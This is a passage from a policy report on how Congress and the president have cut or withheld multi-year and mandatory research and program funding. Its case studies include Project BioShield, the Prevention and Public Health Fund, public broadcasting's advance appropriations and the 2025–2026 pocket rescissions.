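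Whether the transfers hurt preparedness is debatable. Nearly all the money stayed in biodefense or pandemic work. By law, HHS could use the fund only to buy products, and many products needed funding at an earlier stage. In 2006 Congress responded to problems with BioShield's purchasing by creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS office that pays for advanced development and oversees BioShield purchases. BARDA received the $1.825 billion. The transfers can be read as Congress correcting a badly designed program by moving money to where it would do more good, which a rigid ten-year commitment would have prevented.

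The less generous reading is that each transfer saved appropriators from finding new money. NIH's infectious disease institute, for example, already had its own annual appropriation when it received $304 million from BioShield. If Congress would have funded some of that research anyway, the ten-year fund was partly paying for ordinary budgets, much as the Cures account partly paid for BRAIN's.

HHS signed contracts for 12 products against anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, radiation and nerve agents. They included 29 million doses of the existing anthrax vaccine and 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for people who can't safely take the standard one. But the Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2014, the government still had nothing for many of the threats it considered most serious. HHS had not used BioShield to buy a product against Ebola, plague or tularemia, all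 of which were on the official threat list. It is hard to know whether another $2 billion for purchases would have changed that, since purchase money does little if no product is close to ready.

When the advance ran out, Congress went back to funding BioShield through annual appropriations. It had authorized up to $2.8 billion for fiscal 2014 to 2018, or $560 million a year, almost exactly the original average. For fiscal 2014 it appropriated less than half of that, $255 million, though the president had requested only $250 million. The appropriation was also almost a quarter below the average of $330 million a year that HHS had committed during the first decade. The new funds were no-year money, which helped HHS time its contracts, but a company deciding whether to start a long development project could no longer rely on a ten-year fund to back the government's promise.

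The BioShield law gave HHS the power to temporarily allow unapproved medical products in an emergency, and that power needed no appropriation to continue. By 2014 HHS had used it to allow tests for a new strain of influenza and for Middle East respiratory syndrome. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans under the same power in December 2020.

### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

BioShield lost money that Congress had already provided. The Prevention and Public Health Fund mostly lost money that was due in later years.

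Public health groups had long wanted a source of funding outside the annual appropriations bills, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created one. It appropriated $500 million in mandatory money for fiscal 2010, rising in steps to $2 billion in fiscal 2015 and every year after that. A Senate committee had proposed $80 billion over ten years, but the final law provided $15 billion.

HHS agencies received about $8.6 billion of that $15 billion, or 57 percent, judging from the yearly totals in Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). Congress amended the fund five times between 2012 and the end of 2022. In most of those laws the change appeared among the savings that offset the law's other costs. The fund's allocation for fiscal 2022 went through four reductions:

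| Step | Amount for fiscal 2022, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | 2,000 |
| After the 21st Century Cures Act, 2016 | 1,500 |
| After a law of December 2017 | 1,250 |
| After a budget law of 2018 | 1,000 |
| After automatic cuts (sequestration) | 943 |

The largest single cut to the Prevention and Public Health Fund came from the Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act of 2012, which took $6.25 billion over fiscal 2013 to 2021. The Cures Act then took $3.5 billion over fiscal 2018 to 2024. Both laws used the money as an offset, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund*. The $3.5 billion equals nearly three-quarters of what the Cures Act scheduled for NIH over ten years, so Congress funded one long-term commitment partly by cutting another. Yeager's *Cuts to Prevention and Public Health Fund Puts CDC Programs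 at Risk* reports that a December 2017 law moved a further $750 million to children's health insurance.

Cutting a future year is politically easy. When Congress reduced the fiscal 2022 amount in 2016, nobody was yet running a program on that money, so no office had to lay anyone off. Congress also kept the full $2 billion a year in the law but repeatedly postponed it. The first amendment to the law moved it from fiscal 2015 to 2022, and the Cures Act moved it to 2025. Under the law in January 2024, the fund would receive $2 billion only after fiscal 2029.

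Congress also took control of how the money was spent. For the first four years, the Secretary of HHS chose which programs to fund, and could choose both old and new ones. In fiscal 2013 the Secretary spent $454 million, almost half of the year's money, on helping people enroll in health insurance. HHS argued that insurance leads to better health, but both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Starting in fiscal 2014, Congress divided the money itself in the annual spending bills and prohibited further transfers. It stopped paying for Community Transformation Grants, a new program of local health projects that had received $226 million in 2012. The money was still mandatory, but each program's share again depended on a yearly bill.

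Most of the Prevention and Public Health Fund goes to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Affordable Care Act called for an "expanded and sustained national investment", but after inflation CDC's core budget never rose above its fiscal 2010 level between 2011 and 2023. The fund supplied between 7 and 13 percent of that budget. Public health groups say Congress used it to replace regular appropriations. The budget figures fit that complaint but don't prove it, because CDC's regular money might have fallen anyway during years of tight spending caps.

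Replacement would also make later cuts more damaging. Congress created the fund to add new activities, but by fiscal 2023 some ordinary ones depended on it. It paid for 61 percent of CDC's immunization program, 51 percent of its tobacco prevention work and all of a block grant that states use for preventive health.

### Type 1 diabetes research and its short extensions

NIH has received mandatory funding for type 1 diabetes research since 1997, under a program paired with one for American Indians. The funding has totaled more than $3.5 billion, according to Breakthrough T1D (2026), a research and advocacy group formerly called JDRF. The group credits the program with helping to produce automated insulin devices, but it also campaigns for the funding.

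The program has lasted almost 30 years without a long guarantee. Its recent history looks like this:

- The stopgap law of March 2025, which appears in the Congressional Record (2025), included one extension of the diabetes programs.
- The deal that ended the autumn 2025 shutdown carried them only to 30 January 2026, according to AZ Public Health Association's *what the new funding deal means for public health* (2025).
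- The spending act of 3 February 2026 extended them to 31 December 2026.

The February act also increased the research program's funding by about a quarter, from $159.2 million in fiscal 2025 to $200 million in fiscal 2026. Frequent extensions provide more opportunities to increase funding, but a laboratory planning a five-year study in the spring of 2026 had less than a year of funding in view.

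Supporters have sought longer-term funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Special Diabetes Program Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025) would give NIH $160 million a year for fiscal 2026 to 2030, as no-year money. Senators Susan Collins and Jeanne Shaheen had introduced a similar bill in July 2025. NCUIH, which represents urban Indian health organizations, noted in *Special Diabetes Program for Indians Faces Funding Cliff Without Congressional Reauthorization* that the Senate bill attracted 11 cosponsors from both parties but did not get out of committee. The House bill predates the increase, so passing it unchanged would cut the program by a fifth in return for five years of certainty. That could still be a good trade for researchers who need to keep trained staff.

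The December deadline falls during the dispute over the year-end funding bill. The text the U.S. House of Representatives published on 8 December includes a title called "Public health and other extenders", similar to the one Congress used for the diabetes programs in March 2025. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Year-end health deal's winners and losers*, reported the same day that Congress might still narrow the $20 billion health package, or lose it if the wider funding deal collapsed.

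The program is also about to lose its two main supporters in the Senate, Collins and Shaheen, who led the effort that won the $200 million and are both leaving Congress. New sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Support from these two senior senators, one from each party, has probably protected the program at least as much as its mandatory status has.

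### Oil and gas, farm science and patient outcomes

The other three accounts were also mandatory, but they ended very differently.

Section 999 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 set aside federal oil and gas royalties for ten years of research on very deep offshore drilling and on natural gas that is hard to extract. An industry-led consortium managed most of the work. Despite the program's dedicated income, fixed term and wealthy beneficiaries, Congress repealed it in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013, when it needed savings to offset the cost of raising spending caps. Critics could reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for research that oil companies could afford.

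In 1998 Congress provided mandatory money for competitive agricultural research grants through the Initiative for Future Agriculture and Food Systems. Appropriators blocked the program in its first year with a provision in the annual farm spending bill that barred the Department of Agriculture from paying staff to run it. They allowed the money for fiscal 2000 and 2001, then blocked it again. Congress renewed the mandatory funding in the 2002 farm bill, and appropriators blocked that too. The Appropriations Committees could make this decision every year, and they didn't feel bound by a commitment made by the committees that write farm law.

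The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund did much better. It pays for studies that compare medical treatments to show patients and doctors which work best. The Affordable Care Act, which also created the Prevention and Public Health Fund, established the trust fund with several sources of money, including a fee on health insurance plans. The trust fund completed its ten years, and in December 2019 Congress renewed it for ten more.

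Most of the trust fund's money goes to the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an independent nonprofit with its own board. Congress authorized the institute by name in the 2010 law and specified that it was not a government agency, but had given Natcast no such authorization.

### What the surviving accounts have in common

Comparing these six accounts can help test explanations of why some accounts last, but it cannot establish a survival rate because the six were hand-picked. People remember them because they were large, controversial or unusually durable, while a small program that Congress quietly dropped in its second year may have left little trace.

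| Account | Promise | What arrived | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004–2013 | About $3.3 billion for purchases, with most of the rest going to related work | Annual appropriations, starting at $255 million |
| Prevention and Public Health Fund | $15 billion for fiscal 2010–2019, then $2 billion a year | About $8.6 billion by fiscal 2019 | Still running in January 2024, at reduced amounts |
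| Type 1 diabetes research | Set yearly amounts, recently for less than a year at a time | More than $3.5 billion since 1997 | Runs to 31 December 2026 |
| Section 999 oil and gas research | Ten years of royalty money | Royalty money until the repeal | Congress repealed it in 2013 |
| Farm research initiative | Mandatory grants under a 1998 law | Two years of grants | Appropriators blocked the rest |
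| Patient-centered outcomes research | Ten years of money from several sources | Funding for all ten years | Congress renewed it for ten more |

Whether a program keeps its money may depend more on how clearly a cut would hurt one group than on how organized its beneficiaries are. Organization is the most obvious explanation, and it fits the diabetes program well, but oil companies, farm scientists and public health groups are organized too, and their programs lost money. Ending the diabetes program would harm people with a single disease, and their main advocacy group would certainly notice. The Prevention and Public Health Fund spread its money across immunization, tobacco, suicide prevention and other work, so a cut to its total for some future year didn't clearly hurt any one group.

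A separate governing body helped the outcomes institute, because HHS could not easily redirect its money the way it redirected the prevention money in 2013. This independence offers much less protection against Congress. The oil and gas consortium lost its funding even though it was outside government, while the diabetes program has survived inside NIH.

Size is a little more informative. BioShield and the Prevention and Public Health Fund, the two accounts promised billions of dollars, each lost about two-fifths of their first ten years' money to other uses or to cuts. The diabetes program takes less than half a percent of NIH's budget, so Congress has little reason to cut it. But being small did not protect the oil and gas program or the farm initiative. Budget deals often depend on many small savings, and cutting a program with few supporters can provide one.

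BioShield would have avoided some of its transfers if it had spent its money quickly. The Prevention and Public Health Fund spent each year's money as it arrived but still lost funding for future years. A ten-year program can therefore lose either a large early balance or its later installments.

The diabetes program has avoided both problems because it never has a large balance or a long schedule, which leaves little for other laws to take, but it can expire whenever Congress is late to renew it. The outcomes trust fund is the only one of the six that kept a long schedule, delivered money throughout it and won a renewal of the same length. Its fee on insurance plans may have helped, because renewing the fund also renewed some of the revenue to pay for it. But the oil and gas program also had its own revenue, and Congress kept the royalties.

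## How can a later Congress take protected money back?

Congress repealed the oil and gas program and renewed the outcomes trust fund, but it could legally have repealed either, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from changing an ordinary law. The Supreme Court applied this principle to the states in 1879. Ohio had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and the Court held that this did not bind later legislatures. A later Congress could likewise repeal a law that promised ten years of money for AI preparation work, even if that law declared the promise permanent.

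### Should Congress be able to bind its successors?

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and scholars should abandon the rule that one Congress cannot bind a later one. They would let Congress make a law harder to repeal by adding a condition to it. For example, Congress could provide $1 billion a year for research and require a two-thirds vote in both chambers to reduce it. The two-thirds requirement would also have to apply to its own repeal, or a later majority could repeal it first and then cut the money.

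They mainly argue that governments sometimes get better results when others can rely on their promises. A lender may charge less interest if a future government would need a supermajority to repudiate the debt. A scientist deciding whether to move into a new field might reason similarly about research money. Legislators may also want to protect a decision from pressure they expect to face later, as they did when they gave an independent commission the choice of which military bases to close.

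Posner and Vermeule also point out that Congress already constrains its successors in other ways. A majority that wants to keep bicycles out of a park can legally replace the cement paths with gravel, and a later majority that likes bicycles will have to pay for new cement. Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow this but forbid a law that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal. Banning such laws can even make things worse. A Congress that cannot protect a large military budget might station troops abroad instead, because they would be politically hard to bring home, and later majorities might have preferred the budget.

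Rappaport and McGinnis defend the traditional rule in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They argue that the Constitution's original meaning forbids such laws, and that allowing them would essentially let a simple majority pass constitutional amendments. Posner and Vermeule had already answered a version of the amendment objection, arguing that a protected law is not an amendment because it still could not change the Constitution's own rules or take away constitutional rights.

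Rappaport and McGinnis think some protection could be desirable, but generally only if a law needs the same supermajority to pass as to repeal. The higher threshold for passage should produce better laws, which would help offset the danger of making them hard to repeal. The 21st Century Cures Act could have met a two-thirds test, since it passed both chambers with more than 90 percent of the vote, but the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 could not have, since it passed the Senate 51 to 50. Legislators might have voted differently on the Cures Act if it had been hard to repeal.

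Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce protected laws, a question on which they explicitly take no position. This gap is serious for a research budget because if a later Congress cancelled the money anyway, the laboratories would need a court to order the government to pay. Sterk also worries about fairness to later generations and about interest groups locking in favors. On interest groups, Posner and Vermeule answer that a lobby might spend more to win a permanent favor but would then spend less each year defending it.

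Loss of flexibility is probably the strongest practical objection to protecting money for AI research. Posner and Vermeule accept that binding a later Congress prevents it from using what it has learned, and say this drawback has to be weighed case by case. In a ten-year AI program, a research plan that made sense in year one could be obsolete by year four.

Congress would also lose some of its power over the executive branch. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) describes the traditional view that agencies follow Congress's wishes partly because they fear losing money the next year. An agency with ten years of money that Congress couldn't take back would have less reason to follow those wishes.

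### Changing what happens when Congress does nothing

Congress can't stop a later Congress from repealing an appropriation. The most it can do is make opponents pass a law to take the money back, and enacting several years of money at once does this. Supporters can then keep the money by blocking that bill instead of passing their own every year.

Posner and Vermeule regard making repeal harder as a weak form of binding. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call it functional entrenchment when a policy is hard to reverse even though no formal legal barrier protects it. Social Security is the standard example, because an ordinary law could cut it but few politicians want to try.

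How much protection a program gets from this depends on how many votes the opponents need. That number varies between five routes, mostly because of the Senate, where it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on a bill:

| Route | Who starts it | Votes needed in the Senate | Money it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rescission | Congress, often in a spending bill | 60 to end debate | Any uncommitted money |
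| Fast-track rescission | The president, by sending Congress a list | Simple majority | Uncommitted money on the list |
| Reconciliation | Both chambers, by adopting a budget resolution | Simple majority | Mandatory money |
| Yearly limit on a mandatory program | The Appropriations Committees | 60 to end debate | One year of mandatory money |
| Sequestration | A law already in force | None | Programs that the law does not exempt |

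The first four also need a majority in the House and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

### Ordinary and fast-track rescissions

Congress makes most rescissions in larger bills, usually the annual spending acts. These normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so the minority party can bargain over which funds those bills cancel. A program with supporters in both parties is therefore fairly well protected, although its supporters may accept a cut to get something they want more.

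The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 created a faster route, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) describes in detail:

1. The president sends Congress a special message listing money to cancel and giving the reasons. The executive branch can withhold that money for 45 days, not counting long recesses.
2. A member introduces a bill containing some or all of the cuts. If a committee has not acted after 25 days, supporters can ask the full chamber to take the bill away from it.
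3. The Senate debates the bill for at most 10 hours, so opponents can't use a filibuster to prevent a vote. Amendments have to be relevant to the bill.
4. If Congress does not finish within the 45 days, the executive branch has to release the money and cannot propose cancelling it again.

Brookings' *Trump wants Congress to vote for his rescissions* explains that the rescission procedure changes little in the House, because a united majority there can already pass what it likes. In the Senate, the procedure means that a program's supporters need 50 or 51 votes to save it instead of 41.

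For decades this hardly mattered. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush proposed 128 rescissions worth almost $7.9 billion and sent most of them in separate messages, apparently hoping to force a vote on each. A member of the House Appropriations Committee complained that each could take more than three hours. Congress instead passed some of Bush's cuts together with many of its own. In 2018, the Senate voted 48 to 50 against taking up a House-passed package of rescissions that President Trump had proposed. As of June 2025, Congress had never used the full procedure, according to Covington's *Trump Recissions May Revive Dormant Process to Fast Track Spending Cuts* (2025).

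Mandatory money can be taken back this way too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 1974 act does not distinguish between mandatory and discretionary money. But when another law requires an agency to pay particular recipients, as with many formula grants, the president may be unable to withhold the money while Congress decides. This exception probably wouldn't cover a research program that chooses its grantees by competition.

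### Reconciliation, yearly limits and automatic cuts

Reconciliation is the other way around the filibuster. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that requires certain committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. The Senate can debate the resulting bill for no more than 20 hours and can pass it by a simple majority. Senators can strike out provisions that have no real effect on the budget, but cancelling money plainly affects it.

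Reconciliation mainly covers taxes and mandatory spending. Making a research account mandatory removes it from the annual bills, where a minority of senators has considerable influence, but exposes it to reconciliation, where that minority has very little. The account is therefore most at risk when one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency and dislikes the program. If only one party supports the program, this is quite likely to happen at least once in ten years.

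The Appropriations Committees can also cut mandatory programs by limiting what an agency may spend in one year. Budget staff call these limits CHIMPs, short for changes in mandatory programs. The committees used such a limit to block the farm research initiative. They have also capped yearly spending from the Crime Victims Fund, which gets its money mostly from criminal fines. Scorekeepers counted the withheld money as savings, which made room for other programs in the same bill. The money stayed in the fund, so the committees could withhold much of it again the next year and count the savings a second time.

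Sequestration can cut a program's money without a new vote. A law already in force sets the conditions, the White House budget office calculates the percentage, and the president orders the cut. Unless the program is already exempt, the cut takes effect if Congress does nothing, so supporters have to pass a law to stop it. Money received early is safer, because the 1985 law that governs sequestration exempts balances that nondefense programs carry over from previous years.

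### Why uncommitted money attracts cuts

Suppose Congress gives a new program $10 billion in no-year money, and the program commits $1 billion a year. After two years it has $8 billion left. The Appropriations Committees are $500 million over their limit on another bill. If they cancel $500 million of the program's balance, scorekeepers subtract that amount from the bill's total, and the committees can keep the rest of the bill's spending. The program still has enough for another seven and a half years, so no laboratory closes and few people complain. But the program has lost the last six months of its ten-year plan, and the committees can make the same cut again next year.

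Reconciliation scorekeepers measure savings differently, by how much less the government will actually pay out. Cancelling money that an agency was unlikely to spend saves little or nothing by that measure, so a program about to commit a large balance is a more valuable target.

Once an agency has signed a grant or contract, Congress has a harder time getting the money back. In special messages to Congress, the president can propose cancelling only uncommitted money. Congress usually observes the same limit in its own rescissions, since cancelling committed money would leave the government with unpaid bills. Congress can pass a law that breaks a contract, but the government may then have to pay damages. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a change in banking law broke its agreements with several financial institutions.

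A signed agreement gives less protection against the agency that signed it, as Natcast's case showed. If an agency cancels an award and recovers the money, the balance may become uncommitted again, and Congress could then take it.

### Public broadcasting loses two years of advance money

Congress designed the funding of public broadcasting to limit politicians' influence over it. In 1967, the Carnegie Commission, a private panel, recommended a nonprofit corporation, funded by a dedicated tax on television sets, to support noncommercial television. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) that year but rejected the tax and funded CPB through annual appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025).

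In 1975 Congress began providing the money two years in advance. A House committee wanted to reduce "both the risk of and the appearance of undue interference" in programs. President Ford had proposed a five-year advance, but congressional leaders and the White House settled on two. Congress continued this practice for almost 50 years.

The last advance, $535 million for fiscal 2027, came in the full-year stopgap that President Trump signed in March 2025. On 3 June he asked Congress to cancel that money and the advance for fiscal 2026, in a $9.4 billion package whose other cuts were to foreign aid and payments to international organizations. The two public broadcasting advances came to about $1.07 billion, according to USAFacts' *What's in the Rescissions Act of 2025?*.

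The House passed the package on 12 June by 214 votes to 212, with no Democrats in favor and four Republicans against. The Senate removed about $400 million of the cuts and passed the rest on 17 July by 51 to 48. The House accepted the Senate's changes hours before the 45 days ran out on 18 July. The president signed the bill on 24 July.

The *Rescissions Act of 2025* shows how exposed advance appropriations are. Its foreign aid cuts apply only to "unobligated balances", so they did not affect aid that agencies had already committed. For public broadcasting, Congress cancelled the amounts for fiscal 2026 and 2027. None of that money was available yet, so the Corporation for Public Broadcasting could not have committed any of it.

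Congress also wrote exceptions into the law. One spared the Feed the Future Innovation Labs, which do agricultural research at American universities, from a $2.5 billion cut to development aid. The exception stopped this law from cancelling the labs' money but did not require anyone to spend it.

On 1 August, CPB announced that it would shut down in January 2026. Most stations had other income, but CPB grants were the largest single source, providing 10.6 percent of public television's revenue and 6 percent of public radio's in fiscal 2024. Senate appropriators left CPB out of their fiscal 2026 bill, and the president's fiscal 2027 budget again included no money for public media stations, according to Protect My Public Media's *President’s FY 2027 Budget*.

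The same Congress provided the fiscal 2027 money and took it away four months later, in a vote that required fewer senators. CBPP, a left-leaning budget research group, explained the difference before the Senate voted, in *Trump Rescission Proposal Builds on Illegal Impoundments, Would Undermine Future Funding Deals*. The March law had needed at least eight senators from the Democratic side, but Republicans could revise it by themselves in July. CBPP warned that Democrats would therefore have little reason to trust future spending deals. The two parties still agreed on most of the fiscal 2026 bills the following winter, so the rescission did not end such deals altogether.

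Advance funding may even have made CPB easier to close. With annual funding, CPB would have had only a few months of fiscal 2025 money left in July, and its 2026 budget would have depended on a bill that needed 60 votes. Because Congress had provided two more years in advance, 51 senators could cancel both at once. But the Senate committee left CPB out of its 2026 bill, which suggests that an annual appropriation might not have survived much longer.

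Supporters of the cut had a reasonable democratic argument. Critics had long considered public broadcasting's news coverage biased and thought the internet had made the service less necessary, and voters had elected a president and a Congress who agreed. The 1974 act that created the fast-track procedure also had broad support from both parties, passing the House 401 to 6 and the Senate 75 to 0.

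Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had called the package "the first of many rescissions bills". But in June 2026 he told House members that his office would not push Congress for more that year, though he left the possibility open, according to Talking Points Memo's *Vought Claims OMB Won’t Try to Force Congress to Approve More Rescissions*. In September the president instead cancelled almost $1 billion by pocket rescission, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*.

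### The Inflation Reduction Act's uncommitted money

Three weeks before he signed the rescissions law, Trump signed a much larger law that Congress had passed through reconciliation. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and the House passed it 218 to 214. The law cancelled uncommitted money from the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate, energy and health law that Democrats had passed through the same procedure in 2022. The 2022 law had given agencies mandatory money for several years, some of it until 2031.

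The cuts affected programs for forests, coasts, national parks, energy efficiency and pollution. How much each program lost depended largely on how quickly it had committed its money.

The largest environmental program in the 2022 law was the $27 billion Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, which paid for clean energy projects through nonprofits, states and other groups. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met its deadline of 30 September 2024 to commit nearly all of the money. When Congress repealed the fund and cancelled its uncommitted balance in July 2025, the Congressional Budget Office expected to save $19 million, less than 0.1% of the original amount.

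The short deadline therefore protected the fund from Congress better than a long one would have, but it did not protect the fund from EPA. The agency had already tried to terminate $20 billion of the grants in March 2025. In August, it also ended Solar for All, the fund's $7 billion program for household solar power. EPA argued that Congress had removed its authority to run the program, even though the repeal cancelled only uncommitted money. Grant recipients sued. A program that commits its money in time can therefore still face termination if Congress repeals the law behind it.

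The same reconciliation law gave large sums to the military and immigration enforcement, with much of the money available until September 2029, so Republicans did not object to multi-year money in general. A future Congress could cancel whatever is left of that money by the same simple majority.

### What keeps programs alive

The Inflation Reduction Act case fits a broader pattern. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic program that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, separating programs that had ended from those that had merged, reorganized or changed names. It then compared the party makeup of each later Congress with that of the Congress that had created the program.

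Programs ended fairly often, contrary to the common belief that they last forever. They were more likely to be cut or ended when the party makeup of Congress had changed greatly since their creation. The study is observational, and changes in party control often coincide with other threats to programs, such as a new president. But it covers far more programs than any collection of famous cases, and it suggests that a change in who holds power threatens a ten-year program more than the passage of time does. Support from both parties at the start should help, although the study did not test that directly.

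*Putting Trust in the US Budget* (Patashnik, 2000) looks at a narrower group, federal trust funds, such as those for Social Security, Medicare and highways. These funds receive income from particular taxes for a particular purpose. Congress can legally change them like any other program, but Patashnik argues that they work as political commitments because people who have paid a tax for a stated purpose feel entitled to what it was supposed to buy. Workers who have paid into Social Security for 30 years are the clearest example.

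Patashnik used case studies, which can show how these commitments work but not how much longer a trust fund lasts than an ordinary account. Calling an account a trust fund also doesn't guarantee it much protection. Superfund, which pays to clean up toxic waste, had a trust fund with its own taxes on oil and chemicals, but Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and did not restore them all until the 2020s. The companies paying those taxes had little reason to defend them.

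The Carnegie Commission's proposed tax on television sets might have given public broadcasting a stronger claim to its money. But many of the people paying it would have bought their sets to watch commercial channels and might not have felt that Congress owed them anything.

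## How can a president withhold money that Congress has provided?

A program that still has support in Congress can lose money, because an agency generally cannot commit its appropriation until the White House budget office, OMB, releases it. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration used this power to hold some money until it expired. It also cancelled grants that agencies had already signed, so committing money quickly did not fully protect it.

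### What the law lets a president delay

OMB releases money to agencies through a step called apportionment. This is usually routine, but OMB can release less than an agency expects or attach conditions. On 29 July 2025, it released NIH's money with a footnote that let NIH pay its staff but not issue research grants. OMB dropped the restriction the same day, after it became public. NIH had nine weeks left to commit its one-year money, so even a short freeze could have cost it part of its budget.

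The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits how long and for what reasons a president can withhold money. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend money it had appropriated. According to *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the act assumes that the president must commit appropriated money unless a law allows otherwise. A president who wants to withhold money must send Congress a special message proposing either to delay the spending (a deferral) or to have Congress cancel the funding (a rescission).

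A deferral delays spending. The president can use one to prepare for contingencies, to save money because needs have changed or operations have become more efficient, or to do something another law specifically permits. Disliking the program is not a valid reason. A deferral must end by the close of the fiscal year in which the president proposes it.

A president who opposes a research program can't legally defer its money for that reason, but can ask Congress to cancel the money through a rescission proposal. Policy disagreement is a valid reason for such a proposal, and the president can withhold the money during the 45-day review.

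GAO does not count a delay as an impoundment if the agency is trying to spend the money but needs time for tasks such as writing rules or reviewing applications. It calls these delays "programmatic." It can be hard to tell whether a delay is programmatic or the agency has been told to spend slowly.

### The timeline of a pocket rescission

A pocket rescission combines the 45-day hold with an expiry date. Suppose an agency has $10 million that expires on 30 September 2026 and another $10 million of no-year money, and has committed neither. If the president proposes cancelling both on 25 September, the two amounts fare very differently:

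| Date | Money that expires on 30 September | No-year money |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | OMB withholds it | OMB withholds it |
| 30 September | It expires | It stays available |
| End of the 45 days, if Congress has not cancelled it | OMB has nothing useful to release | OMB has to release it |
| Afterward | The agency cannot make new awards with it | The agency can make new awards with it |

Even if Congress stayed in session all summer, the 45 days would run past 30 September for any proposal sent after 16 August. Long recesses don't count toward the 45 days, so the real cutoff is earlier in most years.

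A president can use the same maneuver on multi-year money in its final year. The agency will have had longer to commit the money, so less should be left by then. But the longer period doesn't help if the agency has been slow or OMB has slowed it down.

No-year money can't lapse this way, but delays in releasing it are harder to challenge. If an agency still has one-year money in September, everyone can see that the money is about to be lost, and the program's supporters can complain or sue. With no-year money, OMB can release a little each quarter and maintain that the program isn't ready for more, and it is hard to say when that delay becomes a refusal. A formal deferral would have to end on 30 September, but the president could propose a new one in October. After two or three years of this, the research team hired to use the money would probably have broken up, even though the money was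 still available.

### Foreign aid in August 2025

On 28 August 2025, 33 days before the fiscal year ended, President Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The largest part was $3.2 billion for international development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025). Another $900 million was for contributions to the United Nations. A proposal made this late in the fiscal year is called a pocket rescission, and no president had used one for nearly 50 years.

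Humanitarian groups sued, and a lower court blocked the move. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, the court found that the administration's reading had "no support in the text" of the 1974 act. The administration then told the Supreme Court that the act had set up a process between Congress and the president, so private groups could not sue over it.

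On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding more than $4 billion. In a short order quoted in Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the Court thought the administration had shown enough, at that early stage, to suggest that the law did not allow the lawsuit, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. The Court added that the order "should not be read as a final determination on the merits".

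But the money was due to expire four days later, so a temporary order was about as damaging as a final one for the organizations waiting for it.

### Domestic programs in September 2026

The second pocket rescission came on 25 September 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the November elections. It covered 11 accounts, all of them due to expire. The White House described the total as nearly $1 billion, but it was about $810 million. Most of the money came from four programs:

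| Program | Department | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee and Entrant Assistance | Health and Human Services | $567.4 million |
| Housing counseling | Housing and Urban Development | $56.1 million |
| Education for migrant students | Education | $24.9 million |
| Minority Business Development Agency | Commerce | $10 million |

The remaining $150 million or so came from several smaller items, including foreign debt relief (Parks, 2026, *Trump takes aim at DEI and noncitizen programs*). They also included a Justice Department office that tries to reduce racial tensions and a series of health department grants that the administration called "blatantly ideological" (PBS News, 2026, *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending*).

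None of these accounts of the package mentions NIH, but they describe the smaller health grants only in general terms, so the package may still have affected some NIH funding.

Much of the money had been available for more than a year. Congress appropriated the housing money in 2025 and gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) until 30 September 2026 to commit it. The refugee money dated from fiscal 2024. These programs lost nearly all of their remaining money despite having the extra time that multi-year appropriations are supposed to provide.

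A pocket rescission works only if the agency reaches late September with money uncommitted. In the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), ten housing groups allege that HUD reached that point by inviting applications five months late, in March 2026, attaching new conditions, and then missing its own August target for awards. About 175 organizations and training partners were expecting money. This is one side's account, but Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, made a similar complaint about the whole package, calling the delay itself an impoundment that the administration had not reported to Congress.

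*The Rescission Package at Year-End* (Carlile, 2026) reports that only $141.1 million of the refugee account's expiring money was uncommitted at the end of August, but $567.5 million was uncommitted a month later. In the last week of the fiscal year, the government made 108 changes to 93 grants for shelters. The changes kept each grant's total value the same but moved $383.5 million of the grants' cost from the expiring money to another year's money. That amount of expiring money was then uncommitted, so OMB could withhold it.

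The shelters kept their grants, but the program as a whole has less money because funds that could have paid for something else now have to cover them. Carlile's figures can't prove why the government made the changes, though the timing is suggestive. They also show a gap in the protection that a signed grant gives, since the grant may bind the government to pay the recipient without binding it to use a particular year's appropriation.

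### Is a pocket rescission legal?

The White House argues that the 1974 act lets the president withhold money for 45 days after any rescission proposal and does not expressly forbid sending one late in the year. It also cites 1977, when money lapsed after President Carter proposed cancelling it. That precedent is weaker than it appears because Carter first made the proposal well before the 45-day cutoff.

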